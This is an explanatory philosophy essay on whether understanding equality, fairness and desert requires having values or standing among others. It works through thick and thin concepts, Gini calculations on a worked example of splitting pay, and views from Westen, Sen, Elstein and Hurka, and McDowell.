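# Whether grasping equality, fairness and desert requires having values of one's own

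## What the question asks

People use the concepts of equality, fairness and desert to compare how they fare and to work out what they owe one another. Desert is what someone deserves, whether reward or punishment. Moral philosophers argue about what these concepts contain and about what a thinker must be like to understand them. Could someone, or something, grasp what fairness is without wanting or caring about anything, and without living among others who can make demands on it?

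A judge, a child and a computer program may all use the word "unequal" correctly. The judge learns that two men committed the same burglary and that one got four years while the other got six months, and she says, "That is unequal." The child sees that her slice of cake is smaller than her brother's and says the same. The program divides the income of a country's richest tenth by that of its poorest tenth and prints "unequal" because the result exceeds a limit its programmers chose.

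What does each of them understand? The judge can explain why the gap between the sentences counts against the court, and she knows that the complaint would be weaker if the man with the longer sentence had several earlier convictions. The child could explain very little of this, but she minds that the slices are unequal and knows whose is the small one. The program only compares a number with a limit, and it would apply the same test to the weights of sandbags and print "unequal" if they failed it.

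"Unequal" may express different concepts when a program applies it to incomes and when a judge uses it as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "unequal in income" as a descriptive term, alongside "square", "wombat" and "beer". So the program's success with income gaps leaves open whether any program could apply the judge's concept successfully.

### Three grades of grasp

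A concept is a component of thought. Someone who thinks that the criminal sentences were unfair has some concept of unfairness and can use it again in thinking about taxes or how to divide a cake. Philosophers dispute whether concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects that words express. On any of these accounts, thinkers show their command of a concept by what they can do with it, and some can do more than others. It helps to distinguish three grades of command, as a working division.

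The lowest grade of grasp is sorting cases as competent users do. A clerk in a complaints office might put letters into a tray marked "unfair" and agree with her colleagues nearly every time, yet be unable to explain a single choice. Researchers who study animals often mean little more than this by "concept". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, they often ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a category.

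The middle grade is explaining the sorting and extending it to new cases. The philosopher Alison Hills lists six abilities that fit this grade well, and *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* quotes her list in order to criticise it. On her account, someone who understands why a moral claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can infer the claim from the facts that support it and, given the claim, supply those facts. She can also do both in similar but not identical cases. Hills contrasts this person with Eleanor, who enjoys meat but accepts from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong. Eleanor may well know that it is wrong, but she may have nothing to say if asked why, or if asked about testing medicines on animals.

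The highest grade is appreciating why the concept matters. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise the price. The manager grants that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't see why he has to justify himself, so he concludes that he should do whatever brings the most profit, and he goes ahead. According to Dishaw, the manager explains the wrongness of the plan impeccably but fails to understand how it bears on what he should do.

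An obvious objection is that the manager understands everything and merely has bad motives. Dishaw answers with a second manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price but raises it anyway, out of greed or self-destructiveness. The second manager's problem is only motivational, whereas the original manager never reaches that conclusion, so the two differ in what they believe as well as in what they want. This is a good reply, but an opponent could still describe the missing belief as a mistake about reasons rather than a failure to understand wrongness.

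A different objection challenges the middle grade. If the manager does not see that wrongness counts against an action, he may not know what wrongness is, and then it is unclear how he could understand why his plan is wrong. Dishaw thinks this standard is too demanding. Suppose Alice does not know that ophthalmologists are doctors. She can still understand why Zoe became one if Zoe was drawn by the pay and the chance to help people. If Zoe wanted the prestige of being a doctor, Alice's ignorance makes it harder for her to understand Zoe's choice. A gap in someone's grasp of a thing undermines their understanding of an explanation only when the explanation depends on what is missing, and the manager's explanation of why his plan is wrong does not depend on the fact that wrongness is a reason not to act.

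A person can also appreciate more about a moral situation than she can explain. Dishaw's example is Anna, a journalist leaving for a dangerous region, who must either lie to her family or leave them sick with worry. She gives weight to both considerations and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that telling the truth was the right choice. Anna cannot understand why it was right, since she does not believe that it was, but she still understands a good deal about her situation. The child with the small slice may also appreciate more than they can explain, although wanting more cake is not the same as appreciating that the division was unfair.

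The borders between the grades are open to challenge. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* rejects Hills's account as too narrow, in part because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. The paper holds instead that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. The grades are still worth keeping, because the answer to the main question may differ between them.

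A system can sort incomes into equal and unequal without caring about anything, as the tax program does. It is less clear whether a system could apply the word "unfair" in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes a disagreement between R. M. Hare and John McDowell over whether a person could predict how a community will apply an evaluative word while standing wholly outside its way of valuing things. Hare thought this was possible because the person could observe what the new cases have in common with the old ones. McDowell disagreed because he thought that what the cases have in common is itself a matter of value.

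McDowell's doubt about sorting may also apply to explaining and extending a concept, although these seem easier for a thinker without values because nothing on Hills's list mentions feeling or wanting. Any two cases are similar in countless ways, so a thinker who extends a concept to "similar" cases has to find the similarity that matters. The doubt applies if finding that similarity takes some sympathy with the point of fairness.

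Appreciating why unfairness matters might mean knowing that it matters to people and what they do about it. A system without values could presumably learn this, as it could learn other facts about people. Appreciation might instead mean having the right emotional experience. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* takes this view and borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Bourget: someone can know that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth but only really grasp it on seeing a football beside an apple seed. Emotion is supposed to give us a similar grasp of wrongness. If appreciation requires this, a system to which nothing matters lacks it more or less by definition, and the only remaining question is whether the requirement is sensible.

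Dishaw's version lies between these and is the hardest to settle. Could a thinker that wants nothing conclude that it should not act unfairly? *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (Moore 2003) partly defends the work of the moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that every reason a person has to act rests on some value, desire, project or commitment. If Williams was right, a thinker with no motivations has no reasons of its own to act, though it might still work out what the judge has reason to do.

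### Values, standpoint, thick and thin

Values are lasting concerns that make some outcomes matter to their holder and guide what the holder does. The judge's concern for even-handed courts is a value because it will last beyond this case and moves her to do something about the burglar's sentence. An aim is just an outcome that a person or device works towards. People usually have aims because of what they value, but a thermostat works towards twenty degrees because someone turned a dial, and there is no reason to think the temperature matters to the thermostat.

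A machine that pursues one target for years, organises everything else around it and resists every attempt to change it is a harder case than a thermostat. One view is that valuing something consists only in this kind of behaviour. Another is that a target installed by somebody else becomes a value only if its holder feels something about it or can endorse it on reflection. Anyone who claims that a machine with a target does or does not have values has to say which view they are relying on.

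To have a standpoint is to have claims on others and be subject to theirs. The child at the table has one because she and her brother can each wrong the other by taking the larger slice. The tax program has none, although its programmers owe the public an honest count. Having a standpoint is different from having values, and a thinker might have one without the other.

The concepts also differ in how much they describe. Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts such as cruelty, courage and treachery, which combine evaluation and description. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, involve evaluation with little description. Calling an act selfish, for example, criticises it and also implies that the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. In Williams's terms, thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "world-guided".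 Moore's example is infidelity. Accusing someone of it gives people reasons to act in certain ways, and the accusation is false if the accused broke no agreement.

According to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, competence with a thick concept requires knowing both when it applies and what practical relevance its application has in the circumstances. Competence with a descriptive concept, such as water, requires only knowing when it applies. Water may matter enormously to someone lost in a desert, but explaining why requires mentioning the desert and the thirst. Nobody needs a comparable explanation of why courage is admirable. On Dancy's account, then, ordinary competence with "cruel", and perhaps with "unfair", already requires part of what the highest grade adds.

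The "perhaps" is there because fairness is neither clearly thick nor clearly thin. Samuel Scheffler pointed out that "just" and "fair" describe more than "good" does and less than "cruel" does, and Williams later agreed that an important class of concepts lies between the thick and the thin. Arguments in this area tend to use much thicker examples. A favourite is "lewd", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, really has a use only within a particular kind of sexual morality. That morality is an evaluative outlook, meaning the set of concerns that give a community's concept its point. It is far from obvious whether fairness depends on such a local outlook, so an argument that works for lewdness may not work for fairness.

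### Four thinkers

Discussions of whether understanding requires values tend to run together four very different characters.

An outsider has values but does not share the outlook behind a particular concept. An anthropologist studying a community that prizes chastity may be an outsider, and so may someone who grew up with the concept but has since given up the outlook. As Moore explains Williams's view, an outsider can still understand both the concept and the outlook, much as a historian can.

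An amoralist has aims and appears to make moral judgments but is unmoved by them. Dishaw's hedge fund manager, for example, understands the local moral outlook and uses its terms fluently, but does not let it affect how he does business.

A being with aims but no peers has values but no standpoint. Imagine a creature that has spent its whole life alone on an island, hunting for food and keeping its shelter dry. Things matter to it a great deal, but nobody has ever cheated it or asked it for a share, and it has never had to ask for one.

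The last case is the system without values, a thinker that represents the world and reasons about it but cares about nothing. The tax program is a poor example because it hardly thinks. A better example would be a system that had read every law report ever printed and could discuss any of them, but was indifferent to how the cases came out and to everything else, including its own survival.

Most of the literature is about outsiders and amoralists, and drawing conclusions from it about what a system without values could understand requires a further argument. Suppose McDowell is right that an outsider who cannot enter into a community's sexual morality will never master "chaste". The outsider has plenty of values, so his failure shows that having values is not enough to master the word, but not that a thinker without any would fail too.

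The anthropologist's success is no easier to transfer to a system without values. She learns to use "chaste" as the locals do without adopting their morality. But Williams says that she has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of the concept, and she may draw on her own experience of shame or loyalty to do so. A system without values has no such experience. The closest case in the discussion is an outsider who cannot accept the evaluative point of "morally good" even in imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this would be "a very strange person", though apparently not an impossible one. But even this person presumably still has ordinary desires, such as wanting to eat.

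The hedge fund manager is an amoralist who can explain why his plan is wrong, so it seems that a thinker can reach the middle grade without moral concern. But he cares about profit, and through that he knows what it is to have a reason to do something. His case doesn't show whether he would still understand what it means to wrong people if he had never cared about anything. Anyone who uses him as evidence about a system without values would have to show that his love of money contributes nothing to his understanding. If the islander turned out to have no idea of fairness, its solitude would be the more likely explanation, since it already has values.

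Philosophers have defended four main answers. Some hold that a thinker must enter, at least in imagination, the evaluative outlook that gives these concepts their point. Others hold that feeling, wanting or planning is part of the concepts themselves, so a thinker incapable of these could at best imitate people who have the concepts. A third group holds that a thinker must stand in relationships with others, because only someone who can owe and be owed can understand what fairness is about. A fourth group rejects all three views and holds that a thinker who can represent the facts and follow the reasons needs no values to grasp the concepts.

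## What is contained in equality, fairness and desert

These concepts are partly arithmetic, and a thinker that cares about nothing can do arithmetic as well as anyone. An example helps show where the arithmetic stops. Ana and Ben have 80 to divide for a job they did together, on which Ana worked six hours and Ben worked two. Ben has medical costs of 20, which he must pay out of his share.

### Measuring inequality

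Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and in a large group it approaches 1 when one person has everything. The formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where xᵢ is the amount that person i has, n is the number of people and μ is the average amount. The top line adds up the gaps between every person and every other, counting each pair twice. For two people the whole formula reduces to the gap between them divided by twice their total, so it can't rise above 0.5.

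If Ana and Ben take 40 each, the gap is 0 and so is the coefficient. If they take the same pay per hour, Ana gets 60 and Ben gets 20, and the coefficient is 40/160, or 0.25. If they want to have the same amount left after Ben pays his costs, Ana gets 30 and Ben gets 50, and the coefficient is 20/160, or 0.125.

On these figures, 40/40 is the most equal split. But the formula works on any amounts, so someone could just as well enter each person's hourly pay or the money each has left after costs.

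| Split (Ana/Ben) | Gini of shares | Gini of pay per hour | Gini of money left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| 60/20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30/50 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0 |

Each split is equal in one column. The 60/20 split pays Ana and Ben the same for each hour of work, but after costs it leaves Ana with all the remaining money and Ben with none. All nine numbers are correct, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which column Ana and Ben should care about.

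The choice of formula also matters. If the job had paid twice as much and they had split it 120/40, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.25, but the gap between them would have grown from 40 to 80. Whether someone says that inequality has grown depends on whether they think gaps or proportions matter. Once people have settled on a formula and a column, though, "unequal" is as descriptive as it was in the tax program.

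### Is equality an empty idea?

In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the ancient principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own, and that lawyers and moralists should give up the rhetoric of equality. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* sets out the argument step by step before criticising it.

In the principle "treat likes alike", "likes" must be people who are alike in a respect that matters morally. The other two readings are absurd. If likes had to be alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, because no two people are. If being alike in any one respect were enough, we would have to treat everybody the same, because any two people have something in common. But to know which respect matters morally, we already need a standard for how to treat people.

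Once we have the standard, however, equality adds nothing to it. Suppose the standard is 10 for each hour worked. Ana should then get 60 because she worked six hours, and Ben should get 20 because he worked two. Saying that they should also be treated equally changes neither amount. Westen thinks the addition is worse than useless because it causes confusion. In Ana and Ben's case, people who call 40/40 "the equal split" may assume that only the other splits need defending.

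Burton replies that rules are empty in the same way. The United States Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, but those words don't settle whether it protects a person who hangs the governor in effigy, or one who hangs the governor. A court has to ask whether each act is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging one's spouse, and which similarities are important. Since judges cannot apply rules without comparing cases, a method of analysis that rejects equality would also reject rules, and Burton concludes that the method is at fault.

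The rule about hourly pay has the same gap. If Ben spent one of his two hours waiting for Ana to bring the tools, did he work for two hours or one? To answer, we have to compare waiting with other things we count as work. Burton is right that applying a rule takes judgment, but this does not give equality any content that would let us choose between the three splits. If anything, it makes the difficulty more widespread, because anyone who applies a standard has to judge which similarities matter.

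Greenawalt (1983), in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality*, objects that the principle of treating likes alike has some normative force even as Westen understands it. He also objects that Westen refuses to count substantive principles of equality as principles of equality. "Everyone who worked on the job should receive the same sum" is a substantive principle, and it condemns the 60/20 split. Westen can call it a rule about sums of money instead, but then he and Greenawalt disagree partly about what to call the principle.

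The two burglars with unequal sentences are a harder case for Westen. Suppose the law allows any sentence between six months and four years. Both sentences are then lawful, and there is nothing to complain about until we compare them. Westen could say that the judge who complains relies on a further rule, that courts should give similar sentences for similar burglaries. But that rule is about how one person's treatment compares with another's, so equality is part of the rule and not redundant. *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, another reply to Westen, points out that his thesis is so absolute that a single counterexample would defeat it, and the burglars seem to provide one.

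The weaker conclusion that equality is incomplete, rather than empty, still holds. Ana and Ben cannot use equality to decide how to divide the money until they know in what respect they should be equal.

### Equality of what?

In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen asks in what respect people should be equal. He examines three well-known answers and finds all of them too narrow.

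Utilitarians want to maximize total utility, meaning happiness or the satisfaction of desires. If each extra unit of money does a person less good than the one before, a fixed sum produces the most utility when the next unit would do everyone the same amount of good. Some utilitarians describe this as giving equal weight to everyone's interests. But suppose Ben's illness halves the utility he gets from any given sum, so that Ana's utility is twice the square root of her money and Ben's is the square root of his. If they share 80 units, total utility is greatest when Ana gets 64 and Ben gets 16. Ben gets less money because his illness reduces the utility he gets from it.

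Sen's own version compares a disabled man with a "pleasure-wizard". Sen grants that disabled people sometimes gain more from extra money than others do, and that utilitarians will then give them more. He objects that utilitarianism does not guarantee this.

One could instead equalise people's total utility. With the same numbers, Ana would get 16 and Ben 64, and each would have a utility of 8. This helps Ben, but it also gives extra money to anyone who needs champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and a beer.

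The political philosopher John Rawls avoided the problem of expensive tastes by comparing people's "primary goods", which include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. He allowed inequalities in wealth only if they benefit everyone, and gave priority to the worst off. If Ana and Ben have a fixed 80 to divide and differ in no other primary good, his approach gives them 40 each and ignores Ben's illness. Sen sees an element of "fetishism" in this, because Rawls compares the goods people have rather than what those goods do for them.

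Sen thinks that no mixture of utility and primary goods gives the right answer. Suppose that Ben has a sunny temperament and is as happy as Ana in spite of his illness, that he has as much money as she has, and that helping him would be expensive. He then has no claim based on low utility, on missing goods or on how much utility the help would produce. Anyone who still believes he should get help must have another reason, and Sen suggests that it is what Ben is unable to do. Sen therefore proposes equality of "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, get enough to eat and take part in the life of the community. He admits that the weight of each capability depends partly on a society's conventions.

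Utilitarians can escape the 64/16 split by defining the scale of utility so that equal gains in utility are always equally important morally. If helping Ben is more important, then by definition money produces more utility when Ben has it. According to Sen, this version of utilitarianism meets little resistance mainly "because it says so little". Whether maximising utility treats Ana and Ben as equals remains an open question as long as utility describes people's happiness or desires. Once utility is defined as moral importance, it is an evaluation rather than a description, and the sum only reflects the judgements somebody used to set the scale.

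Sen tests principles by checking what they imply in stark cases and whether they agree with more general principles that people already accept. A system without values could learn to apply both tests, but somebody has to judge that 64/16 is unacceptable. The system would have to take that judgment from others or find a way to reach it without caring how Ben fares.

### Holdings and standing

These answers all concern what people have or can do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued instead that the point of equality is a society in which people relate to one another as equals and nobody dominates anybody else. Suppose that Ana and Ben get 40 each, but Ana alone decides how to split the money and Ben may not ask her why. Their holdings are equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0, but they do not relate to each other as equals. If they instead agreed on 60/20 after a discussion in which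 either could have refused, they would relate as equals despite their unequal holdings.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that all persons have equal moral and legal standing. The second is that it is sometimes unjust to treat people unequally because of irrelevant traits. The third, and most demanding, is that there is reason to reduce inequalities in people's opportunities or in how their lives go. John Locke accepted equal standing but thought that people could justly own very different amounts, as long as everyone respected the same property rights.

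The encyclopedia calls the claim of equal standing "descriptive", which could mislead, because no measurement could confirm the claim. People differ in strength, talent and temperament, and the encyclopedia agrees that the claim isn't about any such trait. Some parts of standing are easy to describe, such as who may vote or refuse an offer. But to say that all persons have equal moral worth is to say something about how they ought to treat one another, well beyond reporting their legal rights.

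### Desert and claims

As the philosopher Joel Feinberg made explicit, a person deserves something because of some fact about that person. One might say that Ana deserves 60 because she worked six hours. She could not deserve 60 merely because the client is rich, since that is a fact about somebody else.

Deserving something also differs from having a right to it under an agreement. If Ana and Ben had agreed beforehand to split the money evenly, Ben would be entitled to 40 even if he deserved only 20.

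A common view is that people should receive goods in proportion to their merit, so that Ana's share divided by her merit equals Ben's share divided by his. If merit is measured in hours, and Ana worked six and Ben two, a total of 80 should be split 60/20, since 60/6 and 20/2 both equal 10. If merit is measured by output and Ben works three times as fast as Ana, they have produced the same amount and should get 40 each. Someone who had rejected an equal split because it ignores desert would then have to accept it. The calculation doesn't determine whether merit is a matter of time, output, effort or good character.

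Desert cannot simply be a matter of making people better off. Sen gives the example of a woman who should earn as much as the men in her job. Her pay affects her well-being, but her complaint rests on the fact that she does the same work for less, whatever the effect on her well-being. Feinberg connected desert with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, which a thinker with no place among others might never have reason to feel.

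Fairness depends on needs and agreements as well as merit. In the philosopher John Broome's influential account, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason to give a person something because others owe it to them. If a stranger, Carla, would enjoy the 80 more than either Ana or Ben, that may be a reason to give it to her. But she has no claim on the money, so giving her none would not be unfair to her.

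Ana has a claim because of her work. Ben has a smaller claim because of his, and perhaps another because of his medical costs. They might pay his costs of 20 first and divide the other 60 by hours worked, so that Ana gets 45 and Ben gets 15 in addition to the 20. This 45/35 split does not score zero in any of the table's columns, but it is still equal in one respect, because each of them has 7.5 per hour worked after costs. With a little ingenuity, one can find such a respect for almost any split, as we would expect from Westen's argument.

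The calculation assumes that Ben's need gives him a claim on this money and that his claim takes priority over Ana's claim to be paid for her time. Ana might reply that she is sorry about his illness but that their friends, or the state, should help him. She would be disagreeing about what people owe one another, not making a mistake in arithmetic. The word "owe" is evaluative, just as "fair" is.

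### Is justice thick, thin or in between?

If equality, fairness and desert both describe and evaluate, they might seem to be thick concepts, like cruelty. Williams, prompted by Scheffler, placed justice between the thick and the thin. Kyle argues in *Justice, thick versus thin* that Williams gave no good reason for this.

The idea that some concepts fall between thick and thin fits poorly with Williams's original definitions, under which an action-guiding concept is thick if it is also world-guided and thin if it isn't. Those definitions leave no room for a middle category. Many philosophers now solve this problem by treating the difference as a matter of degree, with "good" near the thin end of a scale and "cruel" near the thick end.

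Williams argued that "just" has more content than "right", since being just is one reason an action can be right, and that justice is therefore not a thin concept. Kyle answers that the same reasoning would imply that "right", a standard example of a thin concept, is not thin either. Food and cars can be good but not right, so "right" has more content than "good", and being right is one reason an action can be good.

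Williams also thought that justice is too open to dispute to be fully thick. Kyle replies that people might have rival theories of courage too, and that nobody has shown that such disputes prevent a concept from being thick.

Hare's way of drawing the distinction gives a clearer result. He asked whether the description or the evaluation is more firmly attached to a word. Scrooge can sneer at generous people and we understand him, but if he called selfish acts "generous" we would think he had misused the word. Its description is more firmly attached, which makes it thick. Kyle suggests that "just" passes the same test. Readers understand Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, when he speaks of justice with contempt. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that someone who calls it just to punish a man known to be innocent is only pretending not to know what "unjust" means.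 A person who claims that punishing him might be morally *right* in some emergency may be badly mistaken, but has not misused the word "right".

However, Anscombe's example comes from criminal punishment, and the case of Ana and Ben looks different. Someone can call 40/40, 60/20 or 30/50 just without misusing the word, and people who disagree will argue against the division rather than appeal to a definition. "Just" may therefore have a more definite descriptive meaning in criminal punishment than in the division of money. Kyle notes that, with one exception, writers on thick concepts have mostly ignored such differences between kinds of justice.

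### What "distributively just" means

The exception is *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009), which analyses "just" as people apply it to distributions. Elstein and Hurka want to explain how an egalitarian and a believer in desert can share a concept yet disagree about what it applies to. If egalitarians used "just" to mean "equal, and good for being equal", and believers in desert used it to mean "in proportion to merit, and good for being so", the two sides would be using different concepts. They could still disagree about what makes distributions good, but not about whether the same concept applies to the 40/40 split.

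Elstein and Hurka propose instead that to call a distribution just is to say four things:

1. The distribution is good.
2. There are certain properties that distributions have as distributions, because of how they spread things among people. The concept leaves open which properties these are.
3. This distribution has those properties.
4. Those properties make any distribution that has them good.

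The opening clause supplies the evaluation. On this analysis, if Thrasymachus agrees that a split is just but denies that anything about it is good, he isn't using "just" in its full sense.

The clause about properties supplies the description and rules some things out. If Ana helps a stranger across the road, her act may be generous, but it can't be distributively just because it is not a distribution. Ana's giving up part of her share out of kindness wouldn't by itself make a 30/50 split just either, since that is a fact about how the split came about. Elstein and Hurka leave some cases vague. If a utilitarian calls a 64/16 split just on the grounds that it produces the most happiness, it is unclear whether she is offering a rival theory of justice or proposing to do without justice.

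Ana and Ben can share a concept because the analysis leaves open which properties make a distribution good. Ben may believe that equal shares do, and Ana may believe that shares in proportion to hours do. When they argue over whether 40/40 is just, each then denies what the other says.

The word "any" in the last clause also means that if 60/20 is just because it follows the hours worked, then every other distribution that does so is good in the same way, including one that leaves Ana with the smaller share. This is close to the principle of treating likes alike, so that principle seems to be part of what "just" means, even if it does not determine which likenesses count. Elstein and Hurka acknowledge that McDowell, who doubts that moral judgments follow general principles, would reject this clause.

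Dancy objects to analyses of this kind, arguing that if a word has any descriptive meaning, that meaning could stand alone as an ordinary descriptive concept. Elstein and Hurka agree, but point out that this concept would not pick out the same things as the original word. The descriptive part of "distributively just" applies to every distribution, including one that gives Ana 79 and Ben 1. To pick out the just ones, we have to know which properties make distributions good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this lets Elstein and Hurka separate description from evaluation and still accept McDowell's point that someone who knows only the description could not predict how people will use the word.

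These concepts also involve "good" in a less obvious way, because only the distribution of things with some value raises questions of justice. Elstein and Hurka observe that it would be odd to complain of injustice because some people have more hair on their forearms than others. People disagree about which things have value, so someone who cares only for spiritual goods might see no injustice in unequal pay but a grave one in unequal access to religious teachers. A believer in desert must also make a value judgment about what counts as merit before distributing anything in proportion to it.

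The analysis can't work with just any kind of goodness. Suppose that 40/40 is good because Ana and Ben can pay it out in round notes. That property makes any distribution that has it good in one way, namely convenient, but it doesn't make the distribution just. Elstein and Hurka can answer that they mean *morally* good, since they treat "good" as one of the basic moral concepts and leave it unanalysed. The answer works, but it means that nobody can fully understand "distributively just" without understanding moral goodness, which has much less descriptive content than "equal shares" or "pay per hour".

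If this analysis is correct, a system without values can master the descriptive part of justice, which covers what a distribution is and which shares are equal or proportionate to what. Whether it can grasp the whole concept depends on whether it can understand what moral goodness is.

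## The view that one must enter the evaluative outlook behind a concept

On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the word "just" leaves open which properties make a distribution good. To use the word as a community does, a newcomer therefore has to find out which properties its members have in mind. If McDowell is right, nobody could do this from wholly outside the members' way of valuing things.

Imagine a fishing village where a boat's owner gets a share of every week's catch, even if he stays ashore. The villagers called it unfair when he took his share after a week of drinking, and again when he had stayed home because he disliked the look of the sky. They did not complain when he was ill, or when he went inland to bury his mother. Next week he will stay ashore for his daughter's wedding. Will they call it unfair if he takes his share?

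Most people would guess that they won't. The villagers seem to mind when an idle man lives off other people's work, but they also seem to think that nobody should have to choose between his family and his supper. A wedding forces that choice, as a funeral does. Could somebody reach the same answer without understanding why the villagers mind, by finding a neutral feature that the illness, the funeral and the wedding share?

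### McDowell's argument

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that evaluative words mainly express attitudes such as approval and disapproval. On a simple version of their view, a villager who calls the owner's share unfair does two separate things. She picks out a feature of the division that anyone could notice, and she expresses disapproval of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out McDowell's reply in three steps, which run roughly as follows:

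1. If a value concept can be separated into an attitude and a neutral description that fits exactly the same cases, then a person could learn which cases the concept covers without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the concept's evaluative point.
3. So no value concept can be separated in this way.

If the simple view were right, an outsider who had learned the neutral description could sort every future week into fair and unfair, and would lack only the villagers' disapproval. McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider who knows the villagers' past verdicts and everything that happened in each week, but cannot see why anyone would object to a man's taking some fish. He thinks she would be at a loss about the wedding.

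A thought experiment is weak support for the claim that nobody could succeed. McDowell supports the claim with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, which Croom explains and defends in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to count in twos. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004 and 1008, sincerely believing that he is going on as before. His earlier numbers do not show that he is wrong, since they also fit a rule of adding two up to 1000 and four after that. The rest of us write 1002 because we find the same continuation natural. The villagers' four verdicts also fit many different rules. On McDowell's view, the villagers agree about the next case because they share concerns that make one continuation natural.

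The argument's conclusion is about how value concepts are put together, but its claim about the outsider matters more for a system without values. If nobody can learn which acts are unfair without understanding the point of calling them unfair, and if understanding that point requires having values, then such a system could not even sort cases as competent users do, which is the lowest grade of grasp.

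### What unfair acts have in common

The usual explanation for why the outsider would fail is that the things a value concept covers share no value-neutral feature that sets them apart from everything else. Philosophers call this "shapelessness". Cruel acts have their cruelty in common, but on this view nobody could pick it out in terms that a person with no sense of cruelty would understand.

"Cruel" can't be defined as "causing pain", because dentists cause pain and are not cruel. Someone who lets a mother keep hoping for a son he knows is dead may also be cruel, even though he spares her pain for now. "Causing needless suffering" comes closer, but to know which suffering is needless, one must know which purposes are worth the suffering, and that is not a neutral question.

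One more fact about an act can also reverse the verdict on it. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, gives the example of refusing to share chocolate with a child who longs for it. This might be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and it may be kinder to share if someone has just hurt her feelings. Suppose an outsider lists the features of every kind act so far and concludes that an act is kind if it has features a, b and c, or b, c and d, or e, f and g. The next act may have a, b and c plus a new feature, x, that makes it cruel. Kirchin calls this "outrunning", because kindness might outrun any list the outsider could write.

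Unfairness works in much the same way. A teacher gives one pupil an extra half-hour in an examination, which looks unfair. The pupil turns out to be dyslexic, so perhaps it was fair. Then it emerges that three other dyslexic pupils got no extra time, so it was unfair again, but now to them.

We cannot use arithmetic to say what unfair cases have in common, because each of Ana and Ben's splits was equal in some respect. "Getting less than others" fails too, since the loser of a fair lottery gets less. Broome's formula about claims does identify what the cases share, but only for someone who can already tell who has a claim.

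Some words look easier for an outsider to learn. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that an act is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, and that no one can consistently accept that an act does this and deny that it is rude. An outsider could perhaps learn "rude" from Foot's formula, but only if she could recognise a lack of respect, and it is doubtful whether she could do that without some idea of how people ought to treat one another.

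Fairness still depends on the facts. If two weeks in the village were alike in every detail, including the weather and the owner's reasons for staying ashore, it would make no sense to call his share fair in one week and unfair in the other. Philosophers call this dependence the "supervenience" of the evaluative on the non-evaluative. But as Pryor (2009) explains in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, supervenience guarantees only that there is some factual difference wherever there is an evaluative one. The factual differences need not form a pattern that anyone could follow from case to case.

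Pryor illustrates this with the example of courage. One woman applauds at the end of a speech, another pointedly does not, and a third refuses to give up her seat. All three may be brave. If we then hear that a fourth woman has applauded a speech, we know that her act resembles the first woman's, but we don't yet know whether the resemblance has anything to do with courage.

An outsider might try describing the villagers' reactions instead of the weeks. Kirchin points out that people seldom ask what a neutral description may mention, whether movements of limbs, intentions or subatomic particles. If it may mention reactions, then "weeks in which the owner's share makes the villagers indignant" is neutral and may fit the cases rather well. The fit would not be perfect, because the villagers might be indignant over a false rumour and later agree that the share had been fair. The description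 also doesn't help with the wedding unless the outsider can predict the indignation, which was the original difficulty.

### Can an outsider find the pattern anyway?

McDowell's argument assumes that anyone who separates a value concept into description and evaluation must supply a description that fits exactly the same cases as the concept. Many who favour separation reject this. Elstein and Hurka do, since the descriptive part of their analysis of "just" covers every distribution. So does Stephan Burton (not the Burton who criticised Westen), who suggests that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Putting oneself ahead of two people may not be selfish in circumstances where putting oneself ahead of seven would be, and the meaning of the word doesn't fix where the line falls.

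McDowell has therefore not shown that value concepts cannot be divided into descriptive and evaluative parts. But this does little to show that a system without values could grasp these concepts, because the philosophers who reject his conclusion still agree with him that an outsider must enter the evaluative outlook behind a concept to grasp it.

A more threatening reply is that the outsider might find a pattern the insiders have never noticed. Water was H₂O before chemists discovered it, and a chemist who had never been thirsty could still tell it from other liquids. Perhaps unfair acts also have something in common that no one has noticed. Pryor discusses two philosophers who take this possibility seriously. Simon Blackburn observes that people understand their own reactions poorly, so it should not surprise us if they cannot say what unites the things they react to. Frank Jackson thinks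 that we may need ethical language in practice to capture certain similarities, but that ethical properties are still descriptive, though possibly infinitely complex.

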